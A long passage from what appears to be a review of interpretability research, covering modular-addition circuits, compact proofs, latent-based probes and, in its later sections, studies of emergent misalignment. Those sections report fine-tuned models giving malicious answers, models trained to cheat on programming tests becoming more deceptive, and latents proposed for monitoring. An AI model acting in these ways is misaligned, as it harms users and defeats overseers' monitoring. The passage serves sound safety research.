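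Most of the networks didn't have clean circles. By a strict criterion, 34% of the one-layer networks did, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Some arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve. Zhong and colleagues left these cases for later work, so perfect accuracy on modular addition doesn't guarantee that the clock or pizza explanation applies.

The clock and pizza algorithms are also less distinct than they look from their formulas. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found that the complete scores of a fixed-attention network fit the clock formula better than the pizza formula ($R^2$ of 0.98 against 0.86). Its neurons also carry a weaker wave at twice their main frequency, which helps where the pizza algorithm does poorly. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*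 (2025) treats the two as versions of a single, more abstract algorithm.

Sometimes an algorithm looks messy because researchers have described it in unsuitable coordinates. Networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use every frequency, which suggested a much less orderly method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they looked this way because researchers had analysed them using waves suited to addition. Modulo a prime, every nonzero number is a power of some fixed number, and multiplying two powers adds their exponents. For example, modulo 7, 2 is $3^2$ and 4 is $3^4$, so their product is $3^6$, which is 1. If researchers order the numbers by exponent, the network's weights use only a few frequencies, as they do for addition, and the network turns out to multiply by adding exponents.

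### Why training arrives at waves

None of this says why training chose waves. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, point out that a network can fit every pair without them, and offer an explanation based on the margin. For a network with weights $\theta$, the margin is the narrowest lead of the right answer over its closest rival:

$$h(\theta) = \min_{a,b}\Big[\text{score}(a, b, a+b) - \max_{c \neq a+b}\text{score}(a, b, c)\Big]$$

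Doubling all the weights would increase the margin, so margins are compared only between networks whose weights have the same total size. If training penalises large weights very slightly, the solution with the lowest possible loss also has the largest margin.

Morwani and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer whose neurons square their inputs. They proved that if such a network has at least $4(p-1)$ of these neurons, where $p$ is the modulus (448 neurons for $p = 113$), then in any solution with the largest possible margin, each neuron's weights form waves at a single frequency, and every frequency appears in at least one neuron.

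This explains why waves appear, but it doesn't explain generalisation, because the theorem assumes that the training data contain every pair, which leaves no unseen pairs. The theorem also describes the best possible solution without proving that gradient descent finds it, and it measures the size of the weights in an unusual way. It predicts that every frequency appears, whereas Nanda and colleagues' transformers used between three and five, though their architecture was different.

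Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) deal with unseen pairs more directly in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. They propose that the general solution is slower to learn than memorisation but more efficient, producing larger scores from weights of the same total size, so weight decay eventually favours it. Memorising more pairs takes more weight, while the general solution needs the same amount however many pairs there are, so memorisation should be more efficient below a critical training-set size. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted that a network could lose its ability to generalise if training continued on too few examples. Their experiments confirmed this "ungrokking" and three other new predictions, making theirs one of the few explanations of generalisation to have correctly predicted when it would disappear.

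Newer work follows the weights during training. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) predicts that waves emerge one after another in a two-layer network. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), He, Wang and colleagues show that frequencies compete within each neuron. The winning frequency is the one that starts out strongest and with its input and output waves most closely aligned, so the random starting weights determine each neuron's final frequency. A single neuron gives a noisy answer, but the neurons at each frequency are spread evenly round the circle, so their errors cancel when the network adds their outputs.

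He and colleagues' analysis begins by breaking the weights into waves, which presupposes that waves are the right thing to look for. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, derive the waves from the training data instead. If the first number is fixed at $x$, each second number $y$ goes with the answer $x + y$, so $x$ acts as a shift of $x$ places round the circle. Shifting a wave changes where it starts but not its frequency, and waves are the only patterns for which this is true of every shift. Wang and colleagues show that, while the weights are small, these shifts dominate the updates to each neuron. For every frequency $r$ other than zero, this gives

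$$\frac{d\hat{u}_r}{dt} \approx C\,\hat{w}_r\,\overline{\hat{v}_r} - \lambda\,\hat{u}_r$$

where $\hat{u}_r$, $\hat{v}_r$ and $\hat{w}_r$ are the amounts of frequency $r$ in the neuron's weights for the first number, the second number and the answer. (They are complex numbers, and the bar reverses the sign of the phase.) The weights for $\hat{v}_r$ and $\hat{w}_r$ follow matching equations. Different frequencies don't mix, so each one grows by itself, and the larger its three parts are, the faster it grows. Weight decay, with strength $\lambda$, pulls them all down. Most neurons therefore fade towards zero, and the few that survive have one dominant frequency.

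Wang and colleagues also analyse training on only some of the pairs. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the training labels are random, the main part of the update is, on average, $(1-\alpha)$ times what the complete addition table would produce. Training on a sample of the pairs therefore moves the weights in a direction that also improves the fit to the unseen pairs. This resembles the toy problem with six inputs, where the shared weight grew fastest because all the examples moved it in the same direction.

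But the shared push isn't enough without weight decay. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues trained on 80% of the pairs, with random labels for a tenth of the training set. The outcome depended on $\lambda$:

| Weight decay $\lambda$ | Training pairs with true labels | Training pairs with random labels | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.0001 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
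| 0.0005 | Learned | Not retained | Generalises well |
| 0.001 | Training fails to converge | Training fails to converge | Training fails to converge |

At 0.0001, the network generalises and also memorises the random labels. A description of its waves would explain its success on test pairs but not its answers to the mislabelled pairs, which must come from something else in the weights. These results all concern small networks, and the derivation covers only the period when the weights are small. Even so, they connect the data and the training method to the structure that Nanda and colleagues found by inspection.

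### Turning an explanation into a proof

The claim that the algorithm is right for every pair applies to an idealised version of the network. The real network's scores differ from the ideal ones, so the claim carries over only if the differences are too small to change any answer. The simplest way to check this is to run the network on all 12,769 pairs, but that requires no understanding of how it works.

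Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose using the explanation to do the job more cheaply. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, describe the method in terms of a verifier. This is a program $V$ that receives the network's weights $\theta$ and an explanation $\pi$ and returns a number that is never higher than the true accuracy:

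$$V(\theta, \pi) \leq \text{accuracy}(\theta)$$

The inequality has to hold even if the explanation is false, so a researcher can't get a better bound by making up an explanation. A program that always returns zero is a valid verifier, though a useless one. A program that runs the network on every input is also valid. A good explanation should allow a verifier that gives a bound close to the true accuracy with a fraction of the computation needed to run every input.

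In the idealised sum with five equal frequencies, for example, the right answer leads its nearest rival by 5 − 2.59 = 2.41. If a proof shows that each of the network's real scores is within 1.2 of its ideal score, the right answer must still score highest for every pair of inputs, because the errors can reduce its lead by at most 2.4.

This gives a way to measure whether a description explains the network or only restates its behaviour. A description that lists a unit's response to each input takes as long to check as running the network on every input, while one that captures how the network works is faster to check because the verifier can deal with many inputs at once. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that the approach rewards both accuracy and simplicity, and that there is a trade-off between them.

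Gross and colleagues tested the idea on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. These networks attend more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copy whatever they attend to. Each network has 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The table gives the average results for four proofs.

| Proof | What it takes from the explanation | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy |
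|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | The network's attention and copying are separate, and the order of the numbers barely matters | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Attention also rises steadily with the size of a number, whatever the last number is | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic without one refinement | The same, but with a cruder way of adding up errors | About 2 million | 34.9% |

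The cubic proof takes about one four-millionth of the computation of brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. It relies on Gross and colleagues' proof that if one of these networks is right on certain simpler inputs, with at most three different numbers each, it must also be right on the more varied inputs built from them. Proofs that take less computation rely on more of the explanation and guarantee lower accuracy, partly because the explanation is only approximately true. Among proofs of the same kind, the bounds tended to be higher for networks whose attention followed the size of the numbers more closely.

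Yip and colleagues applied the method to modular addition and found a hole in the existing explanation. Earlier work had described what goes into the hidden neurons and what comes out, but had checked the step between them by trying every pair. Yip and colleagues showed that, in fixed-attention networks, the neurons approximate an integral. Writing $k$ for a frequency already multiplied by $2\pi/59$, it is

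$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \max\left(0,\ \cos\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b) + \phi\right)\right)\cos(kc + 2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(k(a+b-c))$$

Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to the area under the curve. The neuron's input weights set the rectangle's position $\phi$, and the size of the weights sets its width. The sum over neurons is therefore close to the cosine the algorithm needs.

The error of such an approximation depends on how the rectangles are spaced, which a program can check without running the network on any pairs. For the main network, Yip and colleagues proved that the error was at most 48% to 70% of the size of the integral, depending on the frequency. The true error, found by brute force, was only 3% to 5%. The bound is informative because it is below 100%, but it is very loose. It also covers only this part of the network and doesn't by itself guarantee any particular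 accuracy. Yip and colleagues attribute the looseness to an incomplete understanding of the integration, since they couldn't efficiently account for errors that cancel between neighbouring rectangles.

Compact proofs can also help choose between rival explanations. Two groups had given different accounts of networks that learn to combine permutations, such as the 120 ways of ordering five objects. Wu and colleagues couldn't get a useful guarantee from either. Using their own explanation, which combines parts of both, they proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks they trained, in a third of the time brute force would take. The guarantee was weaker for the other 55%, which could mean that the explanation is wrong for those networks or that the proof is too crude.

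### What blocks such proofs in larger models

Gross and colleagues say the main obstacle is that small errors compound. After a researcher has described the orderly part of each weight matrix, the remainder looks like noise. The noise from different matrices mostly cancels, but a proof has to cover the worst combination unless someone can show why it doesn't occur. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of several matrices separately, the worst-case error for their product was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. Large models multiply far more matrices, so their errors could compound further.

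People also have to write these proofs by hand for each network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate them using a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but reconstructs many layers from one set of latents. The proof would treat the latents as acting separately and then bound the error from their interactions. This can give a meaningful bound for single layers, but the errors are still too large for a whole model, even a small one that writes children's stories.

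Another approach is to calculate what a network does on average instead of in the worst case. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center, calculates the average output of wide feedforward networks from their weights, without running any inputs. This is more efficient than running the network on a random sample of inputs. So far the method works on networks with random weights, which have no learned behaviour to explain.

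Even a perfect method would need a definition of the right answer. A formula gives the right answer for all 12,769 pairs in modular addition, but nobody has a formula for determining which of all possible images show a cat. *Interactions between crosscoder features* therefore aims to prove that a model has a low loss on its training data. Such a proof could show that researchers understand how the model handles those examples, but a network that had memorised them would also have a low loss.

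## Language-model features and behaviour outside the training data

Researchers lack such proofs for large language models, so they often start from features they have named when they want to know how a model will handle unfamiliar input. A latent labelled "harmful request" should still respond to harmful requests when their wording, format or language changes.

### Classifiers built on latents

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to use latents to detect users who want help with something harmful. They compared two kinds of probe on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, a chat model. A linear probe gives a weight to every dimension of the layer's activations, while an SAE probe uses one or a few latents. The researchers expected the SAE probes to work better on new kinds of prompt, because a classifier restricted to a few meaningful latents should be less likely to pick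 up accidental patterns.

The training prompts came from a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and some contained jailbreaks, text designed to get round a model's refusals. The shifted test set used other sources, two jailbreaks that were not in the training prompts, and harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous-sounding text in capitals. The score was the AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance.

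The linear probe scored 1.0 on prompts like those it was trained on and 0.999 on prompts from a different distribution. Single autoencoder latents did much worse and couldn't fit the training set. Probes using about 20 latents were nearly perfect on the familiar kind of prompt but clearly worse on the other, the opposite of what the team had expected. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap with the linear probe.

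One reason is that the autoencoder discards information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the real activations, the AUC fell by 0.002 on familiar test prompts and 0.048 on shifted ones. The loss was therefore negligible on the kind of data researchers would normally use to check the autoencoder. They also suggest that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, and that latents for accidental patterns may be as easy for a probe to find as latents for the real pattern.

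In an early version of Smith and colleagues' experiment, only the harmless training set contained questions, so one of the best latents for separating the two sets was one that seemed to respond to question marks. Its description was useful here because anyone who read it could predict that the latent would fail on harmful questions. They removed such differences between the sets before the final comparison. This probably helped the linear probe too, so their results understate the value of being able to read the latents.

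Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a broader comparison with 113 yes/no tasks. For each task, they trained an SAE probe, which is a logistic regression on the latents whose average activation differed most between the two answers, and compared it with a baseline logistic regression on the raw activations. Eight tasks had shifted test data, for example in another language or with cartoon characters in place of historical figures. The SAE probes often did worse than the baseline on these tasks.

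In one of these tasks, the probe had to detect the phrase "living room". A latent labelled "mentions of living rooms" had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 when the prompts were in French. Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the latent was more active on the English version than on any other, and not active at all on the French one. A better label would have been "the English phrase 'living room'", but testing on English text alone can't show which label is right.

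The researchers also asked a language model to rank the latents by relevance, based on their labels, so they could drop any that looked spurious. Dropping these raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 for "living room" and 0.052 for another task, far less than the shift had lowered it. Most of the drop therefore came from latents that looked relevant. Labels can also make a good latent look irrelevant. One latent identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

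Results were less consistent for more abstract concepts. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for latents in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question is answerable. They selected latents using 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of short passages with questions about them. On new SQuAD questions, the best latents were about 80% accurate and a linear probe was about 90% accurate. They then tried other kinds of question, including equations with an undefined variable and questions about the ages of celebrities and invented people.

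Both methods performed inconsistently on the shifted data. In layer 31, several latents and the linear probe did well on equations. A few latents did well on celebrities, where the linear probe did badly, and the latents did badly on a set of yes/no questions. The linear probe's results also varied considerably with the SQuAD sample used to train it. For each dataset, Heindrich and colleagues could find a latent that was more than 80% accurate, but it was often not one they had found using SQuAD. Several latents could therefore be labelled "unanswerable question" based on SQuAD but respond quite differently to equations.

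### Why a perfect probe can fail on a new combination

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) gives a geometric reason why probes can fail even when the way the model represents each concept hasn't changed. Suppose a layer's activations are $y = Wz$, where $z$ lists the strengths of the concepts present. If there are more concepts than dimensions, their directions have to overlap, and a rule that is linear in $z$ may have no linear equivalent in $y$.

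A small example shows how this happens. Put three concepts in a plane, with directions $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ at 120° to one another, and let the training texts contain either concepts 1 and 2 or concepts 2 and 3, in varying strengths. A probe for concept 1 has to separate these two groups, and the only line that does so runs along $w_2$. The probe's score is then

$$(w_1 - w_3)\cdot y = 1.5\,(z_1 - z_3)$$

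which is positive for every training text with concept 1 and negative for every one without it. Now take a new text with concepts 1 and 3. Concept 1 is present, but the probe detects it only if it is stronger than concept 3.

The activations for this text still contain the information. They lie between $w_1$ and $w_3$, so a method that searched for the smallest set of concepts that could have produced them would find the right pair. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* reports that such a search, known as sparse coding, succeeds where both linear probes and SAEs fail. An SAE doesn't do this search, because its encoder computes all the latents in a single pass.

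### Features that predict a model's mistakes

A probe's failure doesn't mean that the model will fail too, since the model might handle French living rooms well without the English latent. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the model's own mistakes.

They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and five tasks. In one, PriceTag, the model has to say whether an item's price lies between two amounts. One algorithm for this checks whether the price is above the lower amount and whether it is below the upper one, then answers yes if both are true. The researchers located such intermediate steps by fitting a linear map on familiar inputs and testing it with interchange interventions, the swaps described earlier for small networks.

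Their best method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model still carries out a step of the algorithm on a new input. The researchers run the model on the new input, then copy the activations that represent the step into runs on familiar inputs that the model gets right. The score is the share of these swaps that change the output as the algorithm requires.

A low score suggests that the model has not computed the step properly on the new input, so its answer is probably wrong. The table gives the AUC for predicting whether the model's answer is right, after changes to the input that leave the task the same. "Confidence" is the best of several scores based on the probabilities the model gives to its own output. The two probe columns use the same method, one on features that represent the algorithm's steps and the other on background features that don't.

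| Task | Change to the input | Confidence | Probe on background features | Probe on causal features | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag | Currency format | 0.631 | 0.556 | 0.693 | 0.856 |
| Naming the recipient of a gift | Language of the names | 0.767 | 0.541 | 0.806 | 0.997 |
| Recalling facts | Different worked examples in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.837 | 0.917 | 0.931 |
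| Multiple-choice exam questions | Distracting text | 0.770 | 0.698 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Withholding facts about Harry Potter | Longer prompts | 0.931 | 0.656 | 0.828 | 0.860 |

Counterfactual simulation gave the best predictions for eight of the ten changes that Huang and colleagues tried. With the probe, causal features gave better predictions than background features for seven of the ten. The successful features differ from the latents in the earlier studies because Huang and colleagues chose them for their effect on the answer, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues chose latents whose activity correlated with a property of the text.

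However, a feature can have a causal role without being a good guide to whether the output is right. Huang and colleagues found features like this in early layers, with strong effects on the output, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to make a mistake. The advantage was also small on the exam questions, which range from law to abstract algebra and share little except their multiple-choice format. The method needs an algorithm to check, and nobody has one for most of what language models do. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting generalisation failures as a significant challenge for interpretability.

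### Predicting the rule without finding its cause

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, argue that a feature can predict behaviour without causing it. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Every training string was consistent with two rules. The counting rule requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from left to right, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. Strings like "())(", which satisfy the counting rule but not the nesting rule, appeared only in the shifted test.

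All 270 models were at least 99% accurate on ordinary strings, but their outputs differed on the new ones. Most followed one rule or the other, depending on their depth, weight decay and random seed. The two XOR networks similarly gave the same outputs on every training row, but unlike those networks, these models got all their weights from training.

Li and colleagues then looked at the models' attention heads, two or four per layer. In some models, a head gave distinctly more or less attention to positions where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones. Models with a head that did this on ordinary strings usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings. Checking for such a head improved predictions of whether a model would follow the rule, even when its depth and other settings were already known.

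When the team removed these heads, however, it found that some types had been suppressing the nesting rule. The heads may predict the rule because a model that tracks nesting tends to show traces of it in several places, including some that work against the final answer. A description of such a head passes the test of predicting new behaviour but fails the test of intervention, so it would be useful for forecasting what a model will do but not for repairing it.

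The experiment also shows that a perfect description of a model on ordinary strings can fail to predict its behaviour on new ones. A few one-layer models trained without weight decay judged the new strings by their first bracket alone, although this shortcut gets half of the invalid ordinary strings wrong. Li and colleagues suggest that the shortcut is left over from early training, and that the models learned to suppress it only on ordinary strings.

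### Emergent misalignment

The most closely studied case in large models is an unwanted form of generalisation known as emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues gave OpenAI's finished GPT-4o model a short period of further training, called fine-tuning, on programming requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), this did not happen after fine-tuning on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational.

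At least two solutions fit the fine-tuning data. The model could write insecure code when asked for code and otherwise behave as before, or it could become malicious in general. An explanation has to cover both what the model learned and why it learned the broader solution.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect after fine-tuning models on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They tested the models on 44 questions and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. When asked for quick ways to make money, a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Models fine-tuned on good advice in the same fields did not become misaligned.

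To find out what had changed inside the models, the OpenAI team used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents, which they had trained on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer as the model read pretraining text. The search had four steps:

1. For each latent $j$, they measured how much its average activation on the 44 questions rose after fine-tuning: $\Delta_j = \bar{z}_j(\text{after}) - \bar{z}_j(\text{before})$. They averaged this over nine misaligned models and kept the 1,000 latents with the largest rises.
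2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these latents, by adding a multiple of its direction $d_j$ to the activations at every token: $h \to h + \alpha d_j$.
3. They kept the ten latents that produced the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent.
4. Only then did they interpret these ten, by reading the texts on which each was most active.

The strongest was latent #10, so numbered because its activation had the tenth-largest increase. It is most active in pretraining text on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chat logs it activates on jailbreaks in which users ask the model to play an unscrupulous character. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" latent. Several of the other nine activate on sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice.

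The label "toxic persona" is less precise than "floppy ear". The words on which the latent is most active often have no obvious connection with toxicity, so the label describes the passage as a whole. Steering experiments still support the label. Steering GPT-4o towards the latent (#10) made its answers sound like those of a comically evil character, and steering misaligned models away from it suppressed their misalignment. Steering towards #10 led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, whereas steering towards a sarcasm latent did increase factual errors. No single latent reproduced the full range of behaviour of any fine-tuned model.

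### Did the latent give a warning?

Wang and colleagues report that the rise in latent #10 perfectly separated the misaligned models they examined from the aligned ones. This separation is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had selected the latent partly for its rise in misaligned models and had used questions already known to bring out the misbehaviour. They acknowledge that their case was relatively easy because they knew the behaviour beforehand.

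A fairer test used fine-tuning sets that mixed good and bad examples. The latent became substantially more active when 5% of the examples were bad, even though the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, or when 75% of the code was insecure. Wang and colleagues suggest monitoring such latents for early warning of misalignment.

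Each mixture produced a separate model, however, so the latent's rise didn't precede misbehaviour within a single model. The 5% models never gave a misaligned answer in the test. The latent's rise therefore correctly indicated that more of the same data would cause misbehaviour, but anyone who used it to predict misaligned answers from the 5% models on those 44 questions would have been wrong.

GPT-4o models fine-tuned to cheat on programming tests also scored zero on the 44 questions, but latent #10 was more active in them, and separate tests found that they were more deceptive. This is a better example of a warning, because the latent came from other models and indicated a problem that the main test had missed. But some models fine-tuned on answers written by people gave misaligned and rather incoherent replies even though the latent was not very active. Wang and colleagues think this is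 a different effect. If so, the latent distinguishes two causes of bad answers, but a monitor that relied on it would miss one of them.

The team also checked whether they could have found the latent without knowing what the models would do. When they ranked latents by their rise on the fine-tuning data alone, #10 and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100. A person reading the list might well have become suspicious, but the team still relied on a test for the known misbehaviour to show which latents mattered.

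*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) comes closer to a prediction made in advance. The researchers extracted persona directions before any misaligned model existed, then tested the directions' role in misalignment, using random directions as a control. According to the paper, this order distinguishes finding a cause that was already there from describing a model after the fact.

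### Why the broad solution?

The persona latents help to explain what generalised. If fine-tuning strengthens a general tendency to speak like an unscrupulous character, we would expect the effect to reach questions about money and politics as well as code. This explanation is more informative than "the model became misaligned" because it links the behaviour to something researchers can measure and change.

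Wang and colleagues also sketch an explanation of why training had this effect. During pretraining, the model learns to imitate many kinds of character. Strengthening a malicious one makes insecure code or bad advice more likely, which lowers the fine-tuning loss. But a narrower change that affected only code would lower the loss too, so the sketch doesn't explain why training produces the broad change instead.

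Another experiment, which used reinforcement learning, provides indirect evidence that the broad solution is easy to reach. Reinforcement learning gives the model a single score for each answer instead of an example to copy. Rewarding bad answers in one field still produced broad misalignment. A single score carries little information about what kind of agent to be, so most of the content of the "malicious character" was probably in the model already.

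Turner, Soligo and colleagues have made the comparison explicit, arguing that the general solution is easier for training to reach than the narrow one, and more stable. Their earlier experiments, which Wang and colleagues summarise, show how small the change can be. They produced emergent misalignment with a rank-1 adapter, which leaves the model's weights alone except for adding one simple pattern to a single matrix:

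$$W' = W + ba^\top$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are vectors, so the adapter responds to only one direction in the layer's input and adds only one direction to its output. The group also computed the average difference in activations between aligned and misaligned answers. Adding this direction to an aligned model's activations made the model misaligned, and removing it from the activations of many different misaligned models made them more aligned.

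A small weight change that produces broad misalignment doesn't show that a narrow solution would require a larger change. To test that, researchers also have to train a narrow solution, for example by penalising changes in the model's answers to unrelated questions. They can then compare how well the two solutions fit the data for weight changes of the same size, and how much small disturbances to the weights degrade each one. If the general solution does better, the explanation has the same form as Varma and colleagues' account of modular addition, in which training favours the solution that produces larger logits for the same parameter norm.

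Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for alternative solutions by varying the learning schedule in one narrow fine-tuning task. They found no strong runs that fitted the task equally well while staying better aligned on other questions. We would expect this if the broad solution is much easier to reach, though other schedules or training methods might still produce a narrow one. They could also use a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning to predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. So the pattern of misbehaviour depends partly on how the model already represented the questions.

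If the personas come from pretraining, the pretraining text should matter. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search for latents in four open-weight models. Fine-tuning again strengthened latents related to jailbreak personas, sarcasm and deception. Steering with a single latent made an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and brought misaligned models back to nearly their original rate. The team searched a million web documents for the sources of these latents and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. They did not show that a model trained without such stories would have avoided the effect.

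*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used artificial tasks in which an alternative response stood in for misbehaviour, and varied how much exposure a model had to that response in pretraining. The study then fine-tuned the model towards the response for eight steps on one task in one domain. With an easy task, the response spread to 15–18% of cases in other domains, whatever the pretraining mix. With a hard task, the ratio of this spread to the effect on the fine-tuned task rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 as exposure increased. Pretraining data can therefore affect how far the effects of narrow fine-tuning spread, though in this experiment it did so only for the hard task.

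### Rival explanations and doubts about the effect

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* proposes that narrow fine-tuning erodes the safety training a model received earlier. An experiment by Wang and colleagues counts against the simplest version of this proposal. They fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests and so had little safety training to erode. It became about as misaligned as the ordinary version did.

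Fine-tuning might instead damage the model's ability to keep different characters apart, rather than move it towards a particular one. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests a way to distinguish these explanations. Researchers would fine-tune a model on harmful data while also training it to keep answering questionnaires in character as it did before. If the model still drifted towards a harmful character but kept the others distinct, the drift would not require this kind of damage. The latent's name would fit both explanations, since a toxic character could become more prominent in either case.

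Other researchers doubt that the effect is as robust as early reports implied. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the misalignment but found it very sensitive to minor properties of the training data. Much of the models' apparent rapid realignment after a few good examples depended on the length of the responses. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. The paper also finds only limited evidence for stable internal signatures of the effect. Wang and colleagues also reported rapid realignment, using 120 examples of secure code, and it would be worth checking whether response length contributed there too.

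The measurements are uncertain as well. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) cites work in which measured misalignment changed substantially when the same answers were scored with a different judge or threshold. That work also found that the usual measure doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. The paper describes the reason for the broad generalisation as still contested. Its benchmark scores eight kinds of misbehaviour separately and pairs each harmful training set with a matched harmless one. These pairs would be a good test for persona latents, because a latent that rises equally after both kinds of training can't explain why only one of them makes a model malicious.

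## Whether the explanation lies in the learned features or in the training process

The persona latents describe what changed inside a misaligned model, while the claim that the broad solution is easier to reach is about what training does. Researchers disagree about which kind of account explains generalisation. Some look to the training process, others to the structure it produces, and a more pragmatic group accepts whichever description gives good predictions and control.

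### Studying how the network came about

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) note in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. But the trained network has millions of weights, and nobody can say how they distinguish a cat from a dog. They think that understanding requires a compact description, and they doubt that a network trained on a complex task has one.

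They compare two games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. No such short list is known for playing Go well, and any small set of rules leaves out much that matters. They expect image classifiers to resemble Go, because most of what a classifier knows comes from a complicated world. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil and are often held by children or clowns, and these facts don't follow from any general principle. They therefore recommend studying the architecture, the loss function and the learning rule, which fit into a few equations and can be reused to build other networks.

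Lillicrap and Kording also say they would change their minds if a description of a trained network let someone write a powerful network directly in code, without training it. Cammarata and colleagues wrote GoogLeNet's curve detectors this way, and a programmer could use the rotation algorithm to write a network for modular addition, but nobody has written a whole image classifier this way.

But the training recipe has the same weakness as many feature descriptions. Zhang and colleagues used the same architecture, loss function and learning rule for true and shuffled labels, so a description of the recipe fits both the network that generalises and the one that doesn't. Only the labels differed, and they are part of the data, which Lillicrap and Kording regard as the part that nobody can communicate. An explanation of the difference needs at least a short statement about the data, for example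 that pictures with the same label share patterns, but it needn't describe the data in full.

Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct Fit to Nature*, emphasise the data more. They argue that brains and artificial networks use millions of adjustable connections to fit a very large number of observations directly, and then interpolate between those observations. On this view, neither brains nor networks need to learn the simple rules that generated the observations, and researchers who find elegant design principles in the result are often misreading it.

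Joining dots on a graph shows how this could work. Suppose we plot $y = x^2$ at every tenth between 0 and 10 and connect the 101 points with straight lines. Between the points, the lines are never wrong by more than 0.0025, although nothing in the method involves squaring. If we extend the last line to $x = 20$, it gives 299 instead of 400. A direct fit should therefore do well on new inputs among the old ones and badly on inputs outside them.

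Image classifiers often behave like this. For example, the ordinary ResNet-50 did well on photographs but badly on stylised ones. Modular addition fits the theory less well. Each number enters the network as an arbitrary symbol, so an unseen pair doesn't lie between seen pairs until training has arranged the numbers on circles. The trained network also follows a rule short enough to write down. Hasson and colleagues focus mainly on natural data, where nobody has found such a rule, so modular addition limits their account but doesn't refute it.

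In *Interpretability Creationism*, Saphra (2023) gives a different reason for looking at training. Saphra thinks that researchers who inspect only finished networks tell "just-so stories" about them. A neuron that responds neatly to some property might be left over from an early stage of training, like the human tailbone, or be a side effect that never had a use. Saphra compares these researchers to the Europeans who believed for centuries that a bird with a cuckoo's egg in its nest was being hospitable to an honoured guest, when only the evolutionary history makes it clear that the cuckoo is exploiting the bird. The remedy Saphra proposes is to repeat the analysis on copies of the network saved during training.

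One of Saphra's own projects needed this check. Text classifiers trained from different random seeds fell into clusters that generalised differently. The team suspected that some training runs had become trapped in the worse cluster, but those runs might only have been slower to reach the better one. Copies saved during training showed that models near the centre of a cluster became more closely tied to it as training continued, although some other models moved to the better cluster.

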